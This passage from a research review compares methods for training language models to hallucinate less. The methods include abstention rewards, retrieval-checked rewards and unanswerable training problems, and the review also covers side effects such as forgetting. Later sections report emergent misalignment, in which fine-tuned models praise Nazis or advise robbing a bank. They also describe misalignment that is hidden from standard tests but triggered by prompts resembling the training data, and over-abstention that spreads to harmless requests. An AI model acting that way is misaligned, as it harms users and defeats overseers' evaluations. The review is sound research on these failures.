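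| Questions | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 15.4 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 0.0 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 45.0 / 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 6.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 0.0 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 25.3 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 12.1 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 0.0 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 47.9 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 24.8 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 0.0 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 75.8 / 16.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and increased errors on every set. The three-way reward reduced errors by 18 to 49 points and lost at most 0.05 correct answers for each error removed. Qwen lost up to 0.14. ConfQA lost between 0.3 and 1.0 correct answers per error removed, though it used a much larger model and partly different questions.

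Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The three-way model gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, but it may have withheld more correct answers than this net loss, because RL also seems to have helped it answer other questions correctly. When the reward instead pushed the model to answer everything, its accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points.

When the model also received web pages with each CRAG question, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. That is a drop of 24.1 percentage points, or 55%, though Wei and colleagues describe it as a 24.1% reduction in hallucination. In their conclusion, they also cite an average reduction of 40.1%, which is again in points and compares TruthRL with a model trained by ordinary SFT. Compared with the original model, errors fell by an average of 35.3 points.

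As expected, raising the reward for abstention reduced both correct and wrong answers. With web pages supplied, a reward of −0.5 gave 57.7% correct and 26.9% wrong, while a reward of +0.5 gave 50.5% correct and 15.8% wrong. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 lost 1.7 correct answers for each additional error removed, so 0 is the better choice unless errors are very harmful.

The grader matters as much as the reward. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to grade answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a rule probably marks many correct answers wrong because of their wording, which makes abstaining look like the best policy.

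The only test of general ability was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, which could be noise, and abstention rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. SFT on the same CRAG questions did far worse. A model trained with a version of R-Tuning, which used "I don't know" as the label for questions the model never got right, abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems.

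### When a model learns to abstain on everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the three-way reward to train the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Early in training, accuracy dropped while abstention rose quickly. With the smallest batches they tried, of 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

The cause is the mix of answers in each group. At the start, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only abstentions and wrong answers. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would be the same if abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0. Lowering the reward for abstention therefore doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining in these groups, unless abstaining earns as little as a wrong answer.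 "I don't know" is also the same reply to every question, so abstaining probably spreads easily from one question to others. Once all the sampled answers are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so the model stops learning and can't recover.

Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse, and so did the three-way model in Gao and colleagues' main comparison, though that model often abstained.

KARL, their remedy, makes the reward depend on whether the model currently seems able to answer the question.

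| Answers in the group | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None right | does not occur | +1 | −1 |

This rule alone would still reward abstention in the groups that cause the problem, so training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward. The model then learns nothing from a group of wrong answers and abstentions, so it has time to improve its answers. The other half use the KARL rule, so the model does not lose the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all the questions use the KARL rule.

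Both halves of the first stage are needed. When Gao and colleagues used only the KARL rule throughout, the model answered 36.0% of the test questions correctly, down from before training. When they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

### What KARL gained, and its effect on reasoning

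The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in the same format as before. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before training | Three-way reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |
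| BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 / 0.5 / 15.8 | 85.5 / 3.0 / 11.5 | 86.1 / 1.3 / 12.6 |
| BBH | 64.3 / 2.1 / 33.6 | 53.4 / 28.1 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 11.3 / 26.2 |

On Natural Questions, KARL reduced errors by 38.6 points (70%) and raised accuracy by 4.0 points. For Qwen, errors fell by 20.3 points (46%) and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The paper writes all four point changes with a percent sign.

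The gain in accuracy looks less impressive beside the Llama model they trained with the right-or-wrong reward alone, which got 56.3% of the questions right and 43.7% wrong. Compared with that model, KARL lost about 0.5 correct answers for each error it avoided. So RL improved the answers a good deal, but KARL gave up most of that improvement in exchange for fewer errors. That may well be a good trade, but comparing KARL with the untrained model doesn't show how many correct answers it lost.

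KARL's advantage over the three-way reward also depends on the score. Gao and colleagues rank methods by a reliability score:

(1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

T, U and F are the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. A model that always abstains scores 0, the same as a model that is always wrong, so the score penalizes abstention heavily. On Natural Questions, KARL's Qwen model scores 51.3 and the three-way model 26.0. But KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, while the three-way model got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong. The three-way model therefore does better on correct minus incorrect answers, by 6.8 to 2.1. KARL does better on that measure in the other seven comparisons on factual and multiple-choice questions.

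The KARL rule can also treat a question as answerable when the model rarely gets it right. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, a group of eight responses includes a correct one 57% of the time, and the rule then penalizes abstention. This may be why KARL makes more errors than the three-way reward.

The GSM8K results support Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL preserves reasoning, but the BBH results are mixed. On BBH, Qwen's accuracy barely changed (67.5% to 67.8%), while Llama's fell by 1.8 points and its abstentions rose from 2.1% to 11.3%. The three-way reward reduced BBH accuracy much more, by 10.9 points for Llama and 6.0 for Qwen. Training on factual questions thus made the models abstain on reasoning problems, much as Recall Rewrite's refusals spread to requests for jokes and poems.

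### A reward checked against retrieved documents

TruthRL and KARL need questions with short reference answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that also works for long answers. The researchers took real user requests that call for facts and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a larger model compares each response with passages from those pages. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

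"I don't know" earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so a model could get full marks by never answering. The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this, because the model can increase its reward with the least change by keeping its correct answers and replacing only the wrong ones. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained as assistants that reason before answering. They used about 2,000 steps of 16 requests each and up to four passes through the data, which implies at least 8,000 different requests.

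The 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the roughly 16 claims it dropped were false. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55.2% of the time, and precision on attempted answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions, so the model lost 0.05 correct answers for each error it removed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost about 0.2.

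They also tested the model when it had to answer every question, which the ConfQA study did not do. Accuracy went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The model's knowledge was intact, so the fall in errors on short questions came from better decisions about when to answer.

The paper's abstract gives three error reductions for this model, all with percent signs, but the first is relative and the other two are in percentage points. The table states them in the same terms as the main results for TruthRL and KARL.

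| Study and test | Errors before (%) | Errors after (%) | Fall (points) | Fall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: CRAG with web pages | 43.5 | 19.4 | 24.1 | 55 |
| Gao and colleagues: Natural Questions, Llama | 55.3 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 70 |
| Chen and colleagues: long answers | 61.9 | 37.5 | 24.4 | 39 |
| Chen and colleagues: PopQA | 71.2 | 26.8 | 44.4 | 62 |
| Chen and colleagues: GPQA | 50.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 43 |

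The tests of general ability are much broader than those in the other RL studies. The average score across ten benchmarks, including the two forced-answer tests, rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell for both models, by 2.0 and 1.4 points, but the test has too few questions to show whether losses of this size are real. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares written responses, the larger model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9.

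These results are good evidence against a large loss of general ability. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training if any benchmark score fell by more than 10%, so their choice of which model to report depended partly on those scores. New tests might show slightly larger losses.

The all-or-nothing reward seems important. When the reward was instead the share of supported claims, the larger model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to pad its responses with irrelevant facts and vague statements that were trivially true.

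### Adding unanswerable problems

Developers often use RL to improve models' mathematics, where a right-or-wrong reward is standard. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects how often models decline to answer. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, using the RL method PPO. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterwards.

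They then used o3-mini to make 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The model being trained earned a reward for replying "I don't know" to these problems and for solving the ordinary ones. The table compares results from the two training mixtures, in percent. UMWP contains unanswerable word problems, and SelfAware contains unanswerable general questions, such as where all the aliens live.

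| Test | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, declined | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
| SelfAware, declined | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| GSM8K, right | 90 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| MATH-500, right | 72 | 72 | 43 | 40 |
| Minerva, right | 23 | 19 | 17 | 19 |

Training on about 4,000 unanswerable problems greatly changed how the models handle such questions, even outside mathematics. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learned almost nothing when these problems made up 10% of its training data and needed 30%.

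Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by five points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 7.5 points. That is too large to be chance, though Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. Faulty training examples may explain part of it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that about 13% failed to produce a sound unanswerable problem. If some of those problems were still solvable, the model was learning to decline questions it could answer.

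They also infer from SelfAware that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. That doesn't follow, because all 1,032 questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that declined every general question would score 100%.

### Learning false facts from rewarded reasoning

All these methods can leave false statements in the model's reasoning. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then correctly answer a question about the highest mountain. If the grader checks only the final answer, training makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

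In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn such statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO and a reward for the final answer. They used 3,609 questions each from TriviaQA and QuALITY, whose questions are about articles and stories. The models had first received extra training on the QuALITY texts.

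They collected false statements from reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of four options. They put these questions to the starting model and to eight versions saved during training. For a false statement h, the memorization score is

m(h) = (share of later versions that choose h) − (1 if the version just before the model wrote h chose it, otherwise 0)

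If the last version before the Arizona sentence did not choose Arizona, and two of the five later versions did, the score would be 0.4, or 40 points. A positive average means models choose the false statements more often after training on them.

The average was 4.83 points. Atmakuru and Goyal also collected false statements about questions not used in training, so the models had received no reward for them, and the average for these was 0.17 points. The effect appeared in all six models on both sets of questions and lasted through a second pass of training. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, with the same coefficient as in TruthRL, reduced the effect only from 5.66 to 5.14 points on QuALITY.

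Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, retracted and unretracted statements scored within 0.2 points of each other for every model. This makes sense because GRPO applies the same advantage to the mistake and the correction.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct answer when seven are correct. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning behind a rare correct answer much more strongly, including any false statements in it.

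In another version of the test, the correct choice was "None of the above". After training on a false statement, models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a fall in abstention, though rejecting three given answers is different from saying "I don't know" to an open question.

The multiple-choice format also limits what the main result shows. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model may pick a false statement from a list without ever producing it unprompted. Judging by the "None of the above" version, the other options were also false, so even a model that can correctly locate Everest would have had to choose a wrong location. Repeating a statement in training could make it the most familiar wrong option without making the model choose it over the correct answer.

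A second measurement used only the question, without the list of options. The probability that the models gave to the false statements rose sharply just after training on them, with no comparable rise for the untrained questions. This makes it more likely that the effect extends to ordinary writing, but doesn't show how often users would see the false statements.

The models also never trained on the questions in the comparison group, so that group differs in more than the reward. False statements from unsuccessful answers to the training questions would be a closer comparison.

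These findings are compatible with the large falls in errors from TruthRL and KARL, because a model can make fewer errors overall while becoming more likely to repeat particular falsehoods. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose by about 3 points over two passes. But TruthRL could strengthen false statements in the same way, because it also lets the model reason first and rewards only the final answer. Its tests would not isolate this effect.

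One remedy would be to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that the work of checking individual statements adds up over a long chain of reasoning. In their experiments, roughly 25% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements. Penalising every false statement could also make a model less likely to propose an idea and then correct it, which is useful in mathematics and programming.

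## How a narrow update spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on one kind of prompt changes weights that it uses for every kind. The training loss depends only on the replies to the training prompts. Many different settings of the weights would give nearly the same replies to those prompts and very different replies to others, so a low loss is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A developer learns about a side effect only by running a test that covers it. IFEval includes requests for jokes, which is how Becker and colleagues found that their model refused to write them.

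### A synthetic task that taught the wrong lesson

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, an early attempt to reduce hallucination. They wanted models to make fewer claims that a supplied text does not support. Such claims are hard to check, so their method, SynTra, trains the model on an artificial task that is easy to check. The model gets a list of random names and must return, for example, the first five that start with E. Any name it returns that isn't on the list is a hallucination.

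They generated 100,000 examples, far more than a few thousand, and used them to train two 13-billion-parameter models. In some runs they fine-tuned all the weights, and in others they trained only a string of numbers attached to the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They also tried adding 50,000 reference prompts, on which the loss penalised any change from the original model's output. The table gives the average hallucination rate on three realistic tasks: answering search queries from documents, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports.

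| What they trained, and on what | Orca (%) | Vicuna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| All weights, names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights, names and reference prompts | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message, names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message, names and reference prompts | 18.3 | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning all of Orca's weights made it hallucinate more on real tasks, even though it improved on the names task. Training only the system message lowered its hallucination rate. For Vicuna, the reference prompts mattered much more than the choice of what to train, and without them even training only the system message did harm.

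The update affects other behaviour partly because correct answers to the names task never contain a line break, so the models learned to avoid line breaks. This can make a model write "The items are:" and stop before listing them. The reference prompts undid much of this effect. With the full method, Orca's clinical reports contained 19% fewer unsupported medical terms and only 1% fewer supported ones, so Orca was not simply leaving out detail. Vicuna's reports, however, contained 15% fewer supported terms.

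Later work suggests that training a model's weights on an artificial task doesn't always backfire. The HypoTermInstruct runs used LoRA and mixed in a large share of ordinary instructions, and biographies became slightly more accurate for all four starting models. But those runs measured false claims about the world, so they don't show whether SynTra's result for Orca would recur.

### Emergent misalignment

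The clearest demonstration of spread comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The trained model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

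How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. So training on 6,000 coding examples is not enough to cause the effect, and insecure code alone didn't seem to be either. The cause seemed to be giving flawed code to someone who expected sound code.

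Models trained on the second control dataset can still give misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. They did this twice for each model. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once.

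Truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA fell significantly in 13 combinations of model and training run, while the broader misalignment appeared in seven. The drop in truthfulness may be the more worrying result for someone trying to reduce false statements, since it also occurred in models as small as 8 billion parameters.

Stopping training early often helped. In five of the seven misaligned runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. However, Schreiber and Goldstein count a stopping point as safe if the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one, and such a test can miss a small difference.

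### Wrong answers on harmless subjects

A dataset meant to reduce hallucination could easily contain wrong answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for example, it told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on the correct answers did not cause misalignment.

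Training on harmless wrong answers can also make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Each set had 1,672 questions and came in five versions, from slightly to absurdly wrong. For a problem whose answer is 108, the mildest version might give 110 and the most extreme 240. When the training set was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest version to over 60% with the most extreme. General capability barely changed.

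Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the cause is a conflict between a model's stated answers and what it represents as true. After training, the model wrote wrong answers, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. The less strongly it had represented the training answers as true beforehand, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions.

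Disbelief and wrongness rise together in those datasets, so their effects can't be separated. A second experiment comes closer to separating them. For each of 12 facts from the news, the researchers generated two sets of training answers that assert the same falsehood. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the models trained on it kept more of their belief in the truth. But the sets also differ in wording, so other features of the text may explain some of the gap.

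Wang and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern neatly, because subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones in their experiments. The disagreement may arise partly because their grader set aside absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong data gave more of those replies.

### What this implies for a hallucination dataset

Using a small dataset does not prevent a narrow update from spreading to other behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' datasets were about half the size of those used for ConfQA and Recall Rewrite.

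Those methods don't necessarily misalign a model, because correct answers and honest admissions of ignorance resemble the control datasets, which were mostly harmless. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not train on abstentions, but they expect that teaching a model to withhold information may work differently from teaching it falsehoods.

The risk comes from labels that the model could recognise as false. If a dataset pairs "I don't know" with a question the model can answer, it teaches the model to say something untrue about itself. The refused joke in Recall Rewrite's training data is one such label, and the labels that Cheng and colleagues based on other models probably included many more. It is unclear whether these mistakes have the same effect as wrong facts, but they are another reason to base labels on the model's own answers and to check a sample by hand.

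MMLU and similar benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since the misaligned models kept their capabilities. Inspecting the training data may not reveal it either. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. To detect the problem, a developer would have to ask the trained model questions about its conduct.

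### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Losing ordinary skills is a more familiar side effect, and LoRA looks like a natural defence because it restricts how the weights can change. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses

W + (α/r) × A × B

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. Training changes A and B, the rank r sets their capacity, and α scales their effect. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

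In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on about 110,000 programming examples, that average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA at that rank also learned less, solving 41.7% of HumanEval tasks after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At rank 256, LoRA closed that gap and still forgot less. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

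Later tests make LoRA look less dependable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that models trained with LoRA usually forget less than fully fine-tuned models that do equally well on the new task, but that some choices of α and learning rate make them forget more. In the experiments on interference with stored facts, LoRA prevented only about a third of the damage. It also doesn't prevent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein found in models trained with LoRA, as did Villegas-Suarez and colleagues.

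### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers move rather than on how much its weights change. Their measure is

distance = average over new-task prompts x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. A developer can calculate it without knowing which old skills are at risk.

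In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using both SFT and RL and trying dozens of settings for each method. RL improved the new skill while scores on six general benchmarks stayed almost level. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

To find out why, they studied a small image network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Distance predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 across both training methods, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change. In the language models, distance had an R² of 0.71, leaving over a quarter of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

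The digit task also shows why RL tends to change a model less than SFT does. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives 60% probability to 4, 19% to 8, 1% to 0 and 20% to 7. RL samples from these answers and reinforces the even ones, which pushes the probabilities towards 75% for 4, 24% for 8 and 1% for 0. An SFT dataset might instead label every even image 0, which is equally correct but requires a far larger change. The divergence from the new probabilities to the old is about 0.2 for RL and 4.6 for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL finds the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. Their main measure uses the opposite direction, but the direction used in the proof predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

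SFT can have the same advantage if its labels are well chosen. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's own probabilities and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. This favours building a small hallucination dataset from answers close to what the model would already write. But abstention training has to change the model's responses to questions where it used to guess confidently, and the experiments don't show how much forgetting that causes.

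### Learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that a model doesn't have to train on its own answers to keep its skills. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use tools and varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the number of examples per step. Lowering both from the values that gave the best tool-use score reduced that score by 1.03 points, or about one question on the 97-question test, and raised the score on a suite of older skills by 9.27 points. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, one setting of supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

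They recommend choosing settings by the sum of two changes:

score = gain on the new task + change in the average score on old tasks

A hallucination project could use correct minus incorrect answers for the first term.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and still found that RL did better, so the dispute is unresolved. The two results may be compatible, because smaller steps could also keep a model close to where it started.

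In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered models' scores on general capabilities by an average of 33.2 points. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) confirms that lower learning rates preserve more of a model's existing abilities. But *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small rate severely impaired learning of the new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports some updates that damaged old skills without improving the new one, and finds no rate that is safe for every model.

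The learning rate also affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Replay, or mixing general data back into the training set, is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) explains that the general examples act as a penalty on drifting from the original model. Replay can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), it helped as much as having 1.87 times the data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

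Mixing in general data does not protect every capability. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on legal or medical material, and half of the 60,000 SFT examples were general. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Changing the data mixture helped some capabilities and not others. SFT caused more drift overall than DPO. These datasets were much larger than a few thousand examples, but a small project that tested only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would also miss this kind of decline. In the HypoTermInstruct runs, training on a mixture with 87% general data still slightly lowered the base models' safety scores.

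Ordinary data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code fully suppressed misalignment on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. When they instead trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, the rate with that prompt was 0.41%.

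A model can therefore pass a behaviour test but act differently when a prompt resembles its training data. ConfQA's cautious prompt might trigger such a change, because every training example included it.

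## What large-scale post-training achieves by comparison

Commercial assistants go through large-scale post-training anyway, so a developer could rely on that to reduce hallucination. Becker and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with a small dataset, because they tested official assistants alongside models they had trained themselves from the same base models. The official assistants usually gave more correct content. But adding more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data did little for accuracy, and in the one model with public intermediate versions, the improvement came later, with preference training and reinforcement learning (RL).

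### OLMo 3, stage by stage

That model is OLMo 3, from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the model's training data and the versions saved between stages. The official 7-billion-parameter assistant goes through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that can be checked, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Becker and colleagues tested the version saved after each stage. They also trained the OLMo base model twice, once on the 3,468 original Open Assistant answers and once on the same answers edited by Recall Rewrite.

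These are the results for 500 biographies. The false-claim counts are again estimates from the other columns, and the supported share excludes refusals.

| Training | FActScore (%) | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 34.7 | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7 |
| Official, after DPO | 66.3 | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7 |
| Official, after RLVR | 72.4 | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8 |
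| 3,468 original answers | 35.2 | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 | 37.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.6 | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 47.3 |

DPO and RLVR together removed about 6,000 false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones, even though the model refused to write biographies of 220 more people. The biographies it still wrote averaged 18 true claims, up from 9, partly because the remaining people were probably better known. Recall Rewrite ended with about as many false claims as the official model but 1,100 fewer true ones.

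The results on WildHalu, whose subjects the models know better, favour Recall Rewrite.

| Training | FActScore (%) | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 75.6 | 7 | 6,939 | 2,000 | 77.9 |
| Official, after DPO | 76.5 | 25 | 7,566 | 2,300 | 76.6 |
| Official, after RLVR | 78.4 | 29 | 7,235 | 2,000 | 78.5 |
| 3,468 original answers | 75.8 | 6 | 7,830 | 2,200 | 77.9 |
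| Recall Rewrite | 82.5 | 40 | 6,730 | 1,400 | 82.7 |

Here the later official stages barely changed the number of false claims. Recall Rewrite made about 600 fewer false claims and 500 fewer true ones than the finished official model. The answers it did give scored about 81% on average, compared with 77% for the official model, so its lead doesn't come only from refusals.

Some of these comparisons are much better controlled than others. The two models trained on Open Assistant data had the same prompts and settings, so the difference between them comes from the editing or from chance in training. Each official stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the jump from 9 to 200 refused biographies must have come from the DPO stage, though we can't tell from the totals which part of its data was responsible. The official assistant and Recall Rewrite differ in their prompts, answers,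 amount of data and training methods, so a gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

Becker and colleagues also ran their general benchmarks only on the Qwen models, so the effect of Recall Rewrite on OLMo's other abilities is unknown. They did not put the Recall Rewrite model through DPO and RLVR either. Those stages might add to its gains or teach it to guess again.

### More data and a finished assistant: Qwen 3

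The official SFT stage did no better on facts than training on 3,468 ordinary answers, and it did worse on biographies. Becker and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B-Base, which they also fine-tuned on Ai2's much larger Tülu 3 dataset. They also tested Alibaba's own assistant of the same size. All columns except the last two are percentages.

| Training | General average | IFEval | Supported, WildHalu | Supported, biographies | True claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
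|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,468 original answers | 69.8 | 57.5 | 76.6 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| Recall Rewrite | 68.9 | 54.3 | 84.2 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |
| Tülu 3 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 34.4 | 2,689 | 1 |
| Official Qwen 3 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 6,100 | 243 |

Tülu 3's 4.4-point advantage over the original answers in general ability comes mostly from following instructions, where it gained 14 points. It scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but that difference could be due to chance.

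Tülu 3 also cut false claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 5,100, but only because the model wrote about half as much. It lost 0.61 true claims for each false one it removed, slightly more than the 0.56 it would have lost by deleting claims at random. Precision didn't rise, which is surprising because shorter biographies are usually more accurate.

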